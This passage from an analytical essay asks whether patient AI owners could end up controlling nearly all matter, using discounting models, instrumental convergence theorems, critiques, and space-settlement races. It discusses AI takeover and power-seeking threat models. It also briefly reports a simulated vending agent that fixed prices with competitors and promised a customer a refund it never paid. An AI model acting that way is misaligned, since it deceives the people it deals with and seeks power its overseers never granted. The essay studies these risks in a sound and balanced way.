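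A leader might keep the peace because war is destructive or risky. Suppose it holds 60 per cent of all matter and has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 30 per cent of everything. The winner would take all that remained, and the loser would have nothing. Attacking would leave the leader with 63 per cent of the original total on average, slightly more than it already has. If the war destroyed 40 per cent, the average would fall to 54 per cent, and the leader would do better not to attack.

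A growth-optimal investor would reject both wars, since it never accepts a real chance of losing everything. A leader that got rich by investing for long-run growth might therefore be unusually cautious about war. It would attack only if victory were almost certain, or if it could fight without risking most of its wealth. Wealth is also an imperfect measure of power. Matter scattered over many star systems would be hard to assemble into an army, and a small owner that could destroy what it was about to lose might deter a much larger one.

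The leader would have one reason to hurry. Its impatient rivals would be using up matter for their own goals, and anything they consumed might be useless to the leader afterwards.

### A small yearly risk over a long time

Even a small annual risk of losing everything becomes large over centuries. If an owner has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing all its property, its chance of keeping it for 500 years is 0.99^500, or 0.66 per cent.

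| Yearly risk of losing everything | Kept for 100 years | Kept for 500 years | Kept for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.66% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 37% |

Owners would have an even chance of keeping their property for 500 years if the risk of losing it were about 0.14 per cent a year. Millidge expects settling the galaxy to take hundreds of thousands of years. For an even chance of keeping property for just 100,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 144,000.

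An owner that knows about the risk will also behave less patiently, because the risk acts like a higher discount rate. In the earlier example with linear utility, a 1 per cent risk raises the most patient owner's effective discount rate from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, so it stops investing in about year 418 instead of year 764. Its chance of still having its property in year 418 is only about 1.5 per cent.

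A risk that is the same for everyone doesn't reduce the advantage of patience. The runner-up, which discounts at 2 per cent, now behaves as if its rate were 3 per cent and stops in about year 274. If both owners escape disaster, the more patient one still ends up about 15 times as rich. An extra risk that only the leader faced, perhaps because it was the most tempting target, would reduce its advantage, and in that example an extra 1.9 percentage points a year would cancel it.

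Whether the danger prevents a single owner from emerging also depends on whether it hits everyone at once. Suppose that 1,000 owners each face a separate 1 per cent risk every year of losing their property. After 500 years, six or seven of them on average will still have it, and the chance that at least one does is 99.9 per cent. If the survivors took over what the others had lost, the losses would concentrate ownership. A single owner is much less likely if the risk is a general collapse of property rights, since that would hit all 1,000 owners together.

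### How long fortunes have lasted

Benjamin Franklin tested patient investing on a small scale. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen for 200 years. According to *Ben Franklin Trusts* (Carosa, 2017), Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century, which implies growth of 5 per cent a year.

Both funds survived, but they grew far less than Franklin projected. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* reports that in 1990 Philadelphia had $2.3 million and Boston had more than $4.6 million. The investment firm Alpha Architect (2015) puts the starting value at about $4,400 per city and Philadelphia's growth at roughly 3.1 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, with no withdrawals, $4,400 would have become about $76 million over 200 years. Part of the gap was deliberate,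 because Franklin allowed the cities to spend some of the money after 100 years. The Christian Science Monitor also blames incompetence, unpaid loans and graft.

Nobody confiscated either fund. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, a trust would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. Franklin's success is weak evidence that the risk is lower, because people are more likely to remember and write about trusts that lasted than ones that disappeared. Both of his trusts were also in the same country, which no foreign power conquered in that time.

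Legislators have sometimes restricted patient investing before it could succeed. Peter Thellusson, a rich London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his estate to grow at compound interest until all his living heirs were dead. It was expected to reach £19 million or more. Parliament responded by restricting such wills. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2006) describes the resulting 200-year-old rule, which limits how long a trust may save its income instead of paying it out. The rule nearly bans the strategy that wins in the patience example.

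A separate rule limited the life of most trusts to roughly 100 years, as The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* explains. In the patience example, the patient owner has only 6 per cent of all wealth after a century, so a trust that had to end then would never come close to dominating the economy.

Some American states have since relaxed these limits. Waggoner's *From Here to Eternity* (2011) describes a fashion for trusts that can last 1,000 years or for ever. Several states allowed perpetual trusts before 1986, but few people seem to have wanted them until Congress introduced a new tax on transfers to grandchildren and later generations, with an exemption that made long trusts attractive. Sitkoff put the perpetual trust industry at $100 billion. The law can therefore change in either direction well within the time the scenario needs.

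Long-lasting human trusts also spread their wealth among more and more people. The legal journal Jotwell reports Waggoner's estimate that a typical family trust might have more than 100,000 beneficiaries after 325 years and over a million after 450. An AI owner without descendants would avoid this problem but might still meet political resistance. In the 1930s, the lawyer Jonathan Holdeen put $2.5 million into trusts locked for 500 or 1,000 years. At 4 per cent a year, that sum would grow to about $820 trillion in 500 years, several times the world's current yearly output. Now I Know's *Franklin's Interest* questions whether the trusts were legal.

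Conquerors have also varied in how much they took. Assadi points out that the British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, and that neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took everything. He thinks taking everything most clearly served the conquerors' interests in 19th-century Tasmania, where the gap in technology was extreme and the islanders had no central authority to negotiate with.

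These cases are less reassuring for a post-singularity economy than they look. Conquerors often left people some property because they needed those people to farm the land, pay taxes and keep order. A conqueror whose machines provided all of this would have much less use for the previous owners.

### Taxation, resistance and conquest

Private ownership could end in several ways, and only some would prevent a single controller. A government could tax the largest fortunes until no owner dominated. To do this everywhere, it would have to be stronger than any owner, and a world government with no rival would itself be a singleton. It would become the scenario's single controller only if it kept the matter it collected and used it for its own goals, instead of returning it to many owners.

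The other owners could also combine against the leader, as the three weaker ones do in Acemoglu and colleagues' example. Several owners would remain, and they could combine again whenever one of them pulled too far ahead. Distance would make this balance hard to maintain. An owner 1,000 light years from the leader would see the leader's holdings as they were 1,000 years earlier, and that owner's call for help would take centuries to reach distant allies.

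Conquest, rather than saving, could still produce a single controller. The winner wouldn't need to be patient, or even rich at the start, if it had a decisive military advantage. This could happen very early if one AI improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Assadi puts the chance of such a software intelligence explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent, because the AI would have to keep improving without new chips and generate all its own data. An early conquest would skip the middle of the six-step scenario, where investors drop out one after another.

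An owner could also combine saving with force. If power followed wealth, the leader in the patience example could seize the rest as soon as it owned more than half, instead of waiting for its rivals to spend what they had.

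## Would agents with different goals all save in the same way?

Even if property rights lasted, the six-step scenario would still require owners with very different terminal goals to begin by investing everything and then stop at different dates. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect them to begin the same way, but not to stop at different dates. If all owners always agreed about the value of saving, they would stop together and finish with equal shares.

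### Why almost any goal seems to require resources

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of almost any design would have "basic drives", such as acquiring resources, protecting themselves and keeping their current goals. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that would appear unless someone deliberately counteracted them.

Bostrom (2012) developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other plans.

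He expects resources to be useful for nearly every goal because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, defences and living things. Resources would also take much less effort to acquire. An agent that could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself, would need only one successful launch, because the copies would gather further resources. Collecting more matter could then be worthwhile even for an agent with little use for it.

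The idea that people with different goals need the same means is older than AI. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, compares Bostrom's argument with the philosopher John Rawls's account of "primary goods", which a reasonable person would want whatever their other aims. Rawls used them to argue that people with different aims could agree on principles of justice, but Bostrom's conclusion is more pessimistic because a very powerful agent might not need anyone's agreement.

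Roko, the LessWrong writer who defends the stability of property rights, once proposed basing morality on these shared subgoals, which he called universal instrumental values. A critic objected that an agent that wants more pleasure in the world and one that wants more suffering both need resources, but each would prefer the other to have none. Roko replied that he was considering each agent in isolation. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the word "universal", because for any action there could be an agent whose only goal is to avoid taking it. So convergence gives most owners a reason to gather matter without giving them a reason to share it.

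Bostrom limits the thesis too. An agent without easy space travel might need too many resources to expand, and one that started late might find that others had already taken everything within reach. He also thinks that equally powerful rivals, which are present at the start of this scenario, complicate the argument in ways that nobody fully understands.

### A model of an agent that strips regions

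*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument mathematically, using a model in which one agent acts on a universe divided into n regions.

1. Each region i is in some state sᵢ, such as "covered in forest" or "covered in solar panels".
2. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Having more resources makes more actions possible.
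3. Each action can change the state of its region, use up resources or produce new ones.
4. The agent scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores, so its utility is U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). It chooses the plan that makes this total as high as possible.

The agent is indifferent to a region if all the region's possible states get the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows, plus some extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually give back the energy used to make them.

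The first of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's three theorems applies when there is a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and it doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan for the other regions. In that case, at least one of the agent's best overall plans extracts resources from that region. The second theorem adds that if those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, all its best plans extract resources from that region.

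The third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region to some extent. Let u be the best score it could get elsewhere without the region's resources, and let Δ be the gap between the region's best and worst possible scores. If the resources would raise the score elsewhere above u + Δ, every best plan still extracts them.

A toy universe made of bits shows how this works. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in one region. It can burn a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X, to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the region contains six 0s and the agent has no other bits, it has to burn three of them to change the other three. If a second region, to which it is indifferent, has six more 0s or 1s, the agent can burn those instead and end up with six 1s.

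Even if the agent cared about the second region, it would turn some of the 0s there into 1s and burn nearly all the rest. Anyone who preferred the original pattern would lose it whether or not the agent cared.

The theorems fit the fifth step of the scenario, in which the last investor takes whatever unclaimed matter it can reach. They also answer the objection that a powerful agent wouldn't bother with any particular planet because space has so much other matter. An agent with plenty of matter elsewhere would still have reason to take the planet's, unless collecting it used more resources than it yielded.

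However, the model can't show when an agent would spend, because only the final state counts and the agent loses nothing by waiting. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model slightly differently, with an agent that adds up its scores at every step, which would change the timing.

Suppose the return on investment starts at 20 per cent and halves every century, as in the earlier example with linear utility, and everything ends in year 1,000. An agent that counts only the monuments standing at the end would build them as late as possible. If it counted each monument once for every year it stood, it would switch from investing to building in about year 624. With 376 years left, waiting another year would reduce the time each monument stands by about 0.27 per cent, which is roughly the return the agent could still earn by investing.

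### When seven kinds of agent would spend

We can use the same falling return to show how owners with different goals switch at different dates. Suppose all owners start with equal holdings and face no shortage of unclaimed matter. Suppose also that they value twice the output twice as highly, unless their goal rules this out.

An agent that wants as many monuments as possible, and doesn't care when it builds them, should wait as long as waiting yields any extra matter. In this example the return never quite reaches zero, so the agent would never build anything. From year 1,764, waiting for ever would add only about 0.014 per cent to its holding, but even that could mean an enormous number of monuments. But if it faced a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing everything, it would start building in about year 1,097. By then it would have about 18 times as much matter as a rival that discounted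 at 2 per cent. This agent is the scenario's most natural winner, if no other owner is as patient.

An agent that discounts the future stops making an investment when the return falls to its discount rate, but different investments have different returns. Bostrom argues that even such an agent need never stop expanding, because discounting reduces the value of the resources a future probe would use as well as the value of what it would bring in. This depends on how long the probe takes to bring in its reward. Suppose a probe uses one tonne of matter and brings in a million tonnes 1,000 years later, a return of about 1.4 per cent a year. At launch, that reward is worth about 48 tonnes to an agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent, but only about 2.5 kilograms to one with a rate of 2 per cent. The first agent would keep launching such probes even after it had used most of its other matter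 for monuments. The last investor might therefore have to share the frontier with owners that had mostly stopped investing.

An agent whose goal can be fully met seems likely to stop accumulating resources early. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so had no downside. A small downside would stop it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted, and each check divides that chance by ten. If each check also carried a one-in-a-million risk of provoking a rival that would destroy the paperclips, the agent would make four checks and skip the fifth. Such an agent might expand without limit in an empty universe but settle for very little when it had dangerous neighbours.

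A miser, which wants wealth for its own sake, might win but would never take the scenario's final step. If it measured wealth in tonnes of matter, it would try to own everything. If it measured wealth by market value, it might prefer to keep some rich trading partners, because its property would have no market price if nobody else could buy it.

An agent that wants a larger share of matter than others may prefer destruction to growth. Suppose it has 60 tonnes and its rival has 40. A war that destroyed 20 tonnes on each side would leave it with a third less matter but raise its share from 60 to 67 per cent. Two such agents would find it hard to stop investing, because whichever started consuming its matter first would fall behind. Once one of them owned everything, it could consume nearly all its matter and still own 100 per cent of what was left, but it would have no reason to do so without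 some further goal.

An agent whose goal has a fixed date can be perfectly patient until then. Suppose it cares only about how many monuments are standing on a single day 500 years from now. Its discount rate makes no difference, because discounting reduces the value of every possible result on that day by the same proportion. The agent would keep investing until just before the deadline, while an owner with a discount rate of 2 per cent would stop in year 332. But an owner with a rate of 0.1 per cent would invest until year 764 and finish with about twice as much as the agent.

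An agent whose goal is tied to one place would save differently. Bostrom argues that an agent that cared only about its home planet would still want resources from elsewhere, to protect the planet and to compute how best to look after it. An agent that wanted to preserve Earth would therefore have to spend on defence from the start, while it expanded. It might grow more slowly than an owner with nothing to protect, and it would never spend everything at once.

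| What the agent wants | When it spends | Does this fit the scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| The most output, at any time | When risk or physical limits make waiting pointless | Yes, if it is the only one |
| Output, preferably soon | When returns fall to its discount rate | It can win only if its rivals are less patient |
| A goal that it can fully meet | Early, unless further checks and defences cost almost nothing | Usually drops out |
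| Wealth for its own sake | Never, by choice | It may win, but the final step fails |
| A larger share than others | Not while it has rivals | It may win, but needs a further goal for the final step |
| Something on a certain date | Just before that date | Only if the date is late enough |
| Something in a certain place, such as a safe Earth | All the time, on protection | It may own nearly everything, but never spends it all at once |

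### Agents that care how they get rich

All the agents in the table care only about results, but an agent can also have preferences about its own actions. Suppose trading agent A wants only profit. Agent B wants to do whatever A would do in the same situation if that is legal, and to make no trade if it isn't. B pursues its goal as consistently as A does, and it makes nearly as much money if most of the profitable trades are legal.

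B still saves, because it copies A. But its designers could also make it prefer to pay out 2 per cent of its wealth each year, or to stop growing at a certain size. An agent can therefore be highly capable without trying to acquire everything. For example, a chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human player without trying to get money or computers outside the game.

Companies would have good reasons to want restrained agents. Few would trust an AI manager that might stake the whole business on a miscalculation or commit a crime whenever it expected to get away with it. But unrestrained agents might outgrow restrained ones. If illegal trades kept an unrestrained agent's return even slightly above a restrained agent's, and nobody punished it, the unrestrained agent would eventually own nearly everything the two held. Restraint would prevent this outcome only if all owners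 shared it or someone could enforce it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves the question of such preferences open. He suggests that, for an observer who knows nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still seek power more often than not. But developers can try to train the aversion into their systems, so they aren't in that observer's position.

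### What the critics dispute

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents reach many different goals, that they would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An owner with several goals might likewise stop accumulating when doing so began to harm something else it valued.

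He thinks the theorems about regions fall far short of proving the third claim. They show that an agent will strip a region if it cares too little about it, but somebody has to decide how much it cares. If developers gave the region where people live a high enough weight, the agent would bring resources into it instead. They could also limit how much utility any gain could add, or tell the agent to avoid actions that people would probably consider catastrophic. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves suggest giving agents better goals or building ones that don't maximise anything, but say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

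Thorstad also objects that these models combine great intelligence with very crude preferences. An agent able to overpower humanity would presumably understand moral arguments, yet the agent in the toy universe can only count bits. This is a fair criticism of the model, but an agent could understand a moral argument without caring about it. Bostrom's paper argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any terminal goal.

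In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires would do. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that the only general tendencies of such agents are to keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance.

This shorter list still gives some support to delaying consumption. A tonne of iron can become a monument or a telescope, but a monument is hard to turn into anything else. But investment usually involves risk, and an agent that wanted to leave less to chance might prefer to lock its iron in a vault. This would keep its options open but wouldn't increase its share of matter, so Gallow's result supports hoarding more than compounding.

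Sharadin questions the step from "resources are useful" to "the agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of them". That step depends on what it means to promote a goal. He considers accounts based on probability, where an action promotes a goal, roughly, if it makes success more likely, and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal. He argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's conclusion. His criticism matters less for an agent that wants as many monuments as possible, because it can compare how many it expects to build with and without the extra matter.

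#### When power is useful to a random agent

Tarsney finds some truth in the convergence thesis. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. He imagines a random agent, whose preferences come from a process that favours no outcome over any other. If one option lets this agent do everything another option allows, and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that option widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

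The prediction can fail when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do. With ten possible outcomes, the example in Tarsney's proof gives an agent two options. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent and leaves each of the others at about 8 per cent.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with A | Chance of a good outcome with B |
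|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one of the ten | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A for protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please chooses B for a better chance of the single outcome it likes. To predict which option a random agent would prefer, we would need to know more about how its preferences arose. Owners of matter might face a similar choice between a small, well-defended holding and a larger one that is harder to protect.

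Tarsney thinks convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. He thinks it predicts behaviour much less well when many agents compete, because seeking power is then dangerous and means giving up other things. The scenario relies on convergence at the start, when there are many owners, but the argument is strong only near the end, when one owner is already far ahead.

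#### How many owners need to keep saving?

The critics show that many agents might choose not to accumulate without limit, but most of their criticisms don't rule out the scenario, because one agent that keeps saving could be enough. Suppose that 1,000 owners start with equal holdings and 999 of them immediately spend everything on their own goals. If the remaining owner doubles its holding 17 times, it will have more than 99 per cent of all the matter the 1,000 owners hold.

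If each of the 1,000 owners had an independent 1 per cent chance of being such an exception, there would almost certainly be at least one. But the chances might not be independent. If a few developers built nearly all the AI systems and gave them similar limits, there might be no exceptions. If the developers all made the same mistake, there might be hundreds, and those owners would keep pace with each other.

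### Would the last owner keep its goal?

An owner that saves for centuries will spend its matter as it first intended only if its goals stay the same. Bostrom argues that agents will usually try to protect their terminal goals, because they are less likely to achieve what they want now if they later want something else. He thinks that for software agents, keeping the same goals is even more basic than survival, because a copy on another machine can continue the original's work, but only if it has the same goals.

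*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. Being rational about means involves taking suitable steps towards the goals one has. An owner that wants monuments saves for them, but once it has abandoned that goal, it no longer has a reason to build any and makes no mistake by not building. An agent that abandons a goal therefore doesn't fail to take a step that any of its goals requires. Whether it had good reasons to choose or drop the goal is a separate matter, which the convergence thesis doesn't address.

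A commenter on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, regards this as a debate over words. He says the agents to worry about are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would have cared about the future victims. Knowing that he wouldn't mind their deaths after taking it would not have reassured him.

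This reply works for agents that care about the world itself, because they have a reason to prevent their goals from changing. An agent that wanted only to satisfy whatever goals it had at the time would have no such reason. Rationality alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the last owner would keep its goal, although its designers could give it a strong preference for keeping it.

Bostrom also lists cases in which an agent might deliberately change its goals. For example, it could make keeping its promises a terminal goal and let trading partners verify the change, so that they would trust it. This would help owners who wanted to arrange mergers or long-term swaps. The last owner could then still be bound by promises it had made centuries earlier, when it needed partners.

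Even a small chance of goal drift adds up. An owner with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of changing its terminal goal would have only a 47 per cent chance of reaching year 764 with the original one. But drift needn't prevent a single owner from emerging. An owner that switched from wanting monuments to wanting telescopes would have just as much reason to go on saving, and its lead would be in danger only if the new goal made it less patient. A single owner could therefore still end up with nearly all matter, as the scenario predicts, but use it for a purpose that nobody had at the start.

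### Patience and profit-seeking in current AI systems

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how language models value the future by asking them to choose between money now and larger amounts later. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o fit hyperbolic discounting better than discounting at a constant yearly rate. A hyperbolic discounter cares a lot about the difference between today and next year, but hardly at all about the difference between 100 and 101 years from now.

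This kind of discounting could lead an agent to keep postponing its spending. Suppose an agent divides the value of anything t years away by 1 + 0.1t, and its investments return 5 per cent a year. A tonne invested for one year is worth only about 0.95 tonnes to it today, so it would rather spend now than wait a year. But a tonne invested for 30 years grows to about 4.3 tonnes, which are worth about 1.08 today, so it would rather wait the 30 years. It would then face the same choice and could decide to wait again. An agent with a constant discount rate of 10 per cent would spend everything at the start.

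The experiment is weak evidence about how an AI owner would behave. The models had no money and didn't have to wait for anything. They had learned from human writing, and people often discount hyperbolically too, so their answers may largely reflect how people talk about money. The amounts and delays in such questions are also tiny compared with those in the scenario.

Simulated businesses test what models do over a longer series of decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a vending machine, with $500 to start and a daily fee to pay. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the highest average net worth, about $2,218, compared with $844 for a human participant. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and it rarely recovered.

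Newer models have earned more. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, again starting with $500, had finished a year-long version of the simulation with about $8,000 on average. In the company's tests, the model coordinated prices with competitors and promised a customer a refund that it didn't pay. It behaved somewhat like agent A, which cares about making a profit but not about how it does so.

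However, Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to have as much money as possible after one year, so its profit-seeking may show only that it followed instructions. The model also had nothing to buy for itself, so the test couldn't show whether it would ever prefer consumption to further investment. The one-year deadline also came from the prompt, and could just as easily have been a week or a century.

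The owners in the scenario would have to save for centuries, and other AI systems might design them using methods that don't exist yet. If the owners still took their goals from instructions, as the vending machine models did, their patience would depend mostly on whoever gave the instructions.

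## How much matter would the last owner have, and when would it spend it?

If one owner outlasts all the others and keeps its goal, it will own nearly all the matter that nobody has used yet. That could be most of the matter within reach or only a small remainder, depending on how much the others consumed and how much was still unclaimed when they stopped investing.

### If matter can be stored but not multiplied

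Suppose two owners each hold half of all matter, and they can store it but can't use it to get more. Both have logarithmic utility. One discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and the other at 3 per cent, so each year the first consumes 1 per cent of what it still has and the second consumes 3 per cent.

| Year | Patient owner's store (share of original stock) | Impatient owner's store (share of original stock) | Patient owner's share of what is left |
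|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 30% | 11% | 73% |
| 100 | 18% | 2.5% | 88% |
| 230 | 5% | 0.05% | 99% |

After 230 years the patient owner has 99 per cent of the remaining matter, but only about 5 per cent of the original stock remains. Each owner eventually consumes exactly the half it started with, so patience delays an owner's consumption without increasing the total.

What happens to the other 95 per cent depends on how the owners consume it. If they burn matter for energy, it becomes unusable heat. If they make monuments or other lasting goods, each keeps what it made. In year 230, the impatient owner's monuments would contain almost half of all matter. The patient owner would have about 45 per cent in monuments and 5 per cent in storage, so the two would still own equal amounts.

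The patient owner would have to seize its rival's monuments before it could break them up and reuse the material, but it would have about 100 times as much matter in store to fight with. So an owner that turns everything into monuments keeps its half only if something other than its own strength protects its property.

### Why wealth can't keep compounding

Compound interest seems to make it easy for the patient owner to increase its wealth. The LessWrong post *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's remark that a 2 per cent annual return over 12,000 years grows an investment by a factor of 10^100, even after allowing for only a one-in-1,000 chance that anyone will receive the money. Hanson was asking whether people who don't invest for the distant future really care about it.

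His arithmetic is correct, but no real investment could grow for so long. At 2 per cent a year, wealth multiplies by 10^80 in about 9,300 years. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so an owner that started with one atom would by then need all of them. A commenter under the post suggested that exponential returns are only the early part of an S-shaped curve, which later flattens.

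Energy would become a constraint even sooner. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) gives figures for the energy available at different scales, starting from the roughly 12 trillion watts that humanity controls now. If that grew by 2 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's whole output in about 1,600 years and all the starlight of the Milky Way in about 2,900. After about 3,900 years, it would match the light of every star that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach. But even light needs about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so within a few thousand years growth would have to slow to the rate at which owners could reach new stars.

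### A frontier that grows with the cube of time

Suppose that settlers spread out in all directions at nearly the speed of light, and that matter is evenly distributed.

1. After t years, the settlers fill a sphere with a radius of about t light years.
2. The matter inside it is proportional to the sphere's volume, so it equals k × t³ for some constant k.
3. It grows by 3k × t² a year. As a fraction of the total, this is 3/t.

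The growth rate is 3 per cent in year 100, 1 per cent in year 300 and 0.1 per cent in year 3,000. If every owner's return equalled the growth rate, an owner with linear utility and a discount rate of 1 per cent would stop investing in year 300, while one with a discount rate of 0.1 per cent would continue until year 3,000.

Suppose these two owners have equal holdings in year 300, and the second claims all the matter reached after that. By year 3,000 the sphere is 1,000 times as large, and the second owner has 99.95 per cent of the matter in it. In this example, the ratio between the discount rates determines each owner's final share. An owner that discounted at 0.1 per cent would end up with about 94 per cent of the matter if its rival discounted at 0.2 per cent, but only about 62 per cent if its rival discounted at 0.11 per cent.

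But matter isn't evenly distributed. The disc of the Milky Way is only about 1,000 light years thick, so the sphere would soon extend beyond it on both sides. The matter within reach would then grow roughly with the square of time, so the return would fall to 2/t and the more patient owner would stop in about year 2,000.

Suppose a one-tonne probe could reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to the Milky Way, in 2.5 million years at nearly the speed of light and claim all its stars, which weigh very roughly 10^38 tonnes. Because the journey takes so long, this gain is equivalent to a return of only about 0.0035 per cent a year. An owner with a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year wouldn't send the probe. A risk of loss acts like a discount rate, so an owner would have to be almost perfectly patient and almost perfectly safe to want more than one galaxy.

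### Would the impatient owner leave the frontier?

The 99.95 per cent result assumes that the first owner gives up the frontier in year 300, but it might have no reason to. The return of 3/t is an average over the whole sphere. Matter near the centre doesn't help the edge advance, because a probe launched from there can't overtake probes far ahead of it that are moving at nearly the speed of light. The first owner could therefore consume its matter near the centre while its outermost settlers kept expanding.

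In year 300, the matter those settlers could still claim is worth about 1.9 times as much to the first owner as everything it already has, even after discounting at 1 per cent. The first owner would abandon the frontier only if further expansion used up most of its matter. If it kept expanding and both owners stayed on their own side of the sphere, each would finish with half.

Expansion might take few resources. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) cites Armstrong and Sandberg's earlier finding that one solar system contains enough resources to send probes to nearly every solar system in a large part of the visible universe. Owners might then claim the whole frontier in a short burst of launches and be free to spend almost all their other resources. Whoever launched first or had the fastest probes would win, and patience would matter only if it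 helped an owner build better probes.

Speed could easily outweigh an early start. Suppose one owner launches probes at half the speed of light, while another spends a million more years developing probes that travel at 99 per cent of it. The faster probes would overtake the slower ones about a million light years out, less than halfway to Andromeda. By Sandberg and colleagues' estimates, probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 36 times as much matter as probes at 50 per cent.

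### Dividing unclaimed matter in advance

Owners could also agree on how to divide the frontier before anyone reaches it. If the two owners in the example each had a right to half of all new matter and couldn't sell that right, both would finish with half, however patient they were. They could divide space by direction, with each owning everything on its side of the starting point. Dividing the frontier in proportion to present wealth would preserve existing inequality. Ord thinks roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so equal shares would give everyone alive today more than two galaxies.

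If owners could sell their rights, however, much of the frontier might still end up with the most patient one. Suppose the right to a million tonnes of matter that settlers will reach in year 3,000 is for sale in year 300. It would be worth about two grams of matter available immediately to an owner with a discount rate of 1 per cent, and about 67,000 tonnes to an owner with a rate of 0.1 per cent. The impatient owner would therefore sell, like the early consumer in the earlier merger example. Dividing the frontier in advance would prevent a single owner only if the rights couldn't be sold or many of the holders were patient.

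Distance would also make any such division hard to enforce, because a court on Earth could hardly stop a probe that had left at nearly the speed of light. Owners could inspect each other's probes before launch, but they would have to control every launch site.

### Settlers who burn what they reach

If nobody can enforce rights to unclaimed stars, settlers might use up much of the frontier in a race to reach it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Each star belongs to whoever gets there first.

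Even if settlers want different things at first, those who stop to enjoy a star fall behind, so after enough generations the leading edge consists only of those who advance as fast as they can. Hanson finds that, on average, just one of the seeds launched from a star at the leading edge survives to settle another. If two survived, their owners could use the surplus to launch a little earlier or fly a little further, and those who did would pull ahead of everyone else.

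This can make settlers willing to pay far more for better seeds. Suppose the danger is the same in every light year of the journey, and only one seed in a trillion survives. Halving the danger per light year would raise the survival rate to one in a million. A settler would then need only a millionth as many seeds, and could justify paying up to a million times as much for each.

Hanson compares the settlers' race to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Settlers at the edge use resources that allow rapid growth and ignore those that take too long to exploit, so the race could leave a lot of matter for slower owners. But a second wave that left from the same place at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of speed and 0.79³ is about 0.49.

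The settlers at the edge would be extremely patient about any investment that kept them there, but none of them would ever get rich. Like the competitors in Scott Alexander's version of the scenario, they could never stop and spend what they had on anything but staying in the race. This kind of race would therefore produce many hurried owners, none of whom would control nearly all matter.

Hanson's result depends on many generations of short journeys, which give competition time to select the fastest settlers. *Space races*, an analysis of rapid settlement, contrasts his model with one in which probes cover very long distances. That model involves only a few generations and uses limited resources, so competition might have less influence on how settlers behave. Hanson later argued in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants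 coordinated during a crucial period. A single owner, or several that trusted each other to respect a division, would not need to race. Losses at the frontier would be greatest if there were many rivals when expansion began.

### How much matter is within reach

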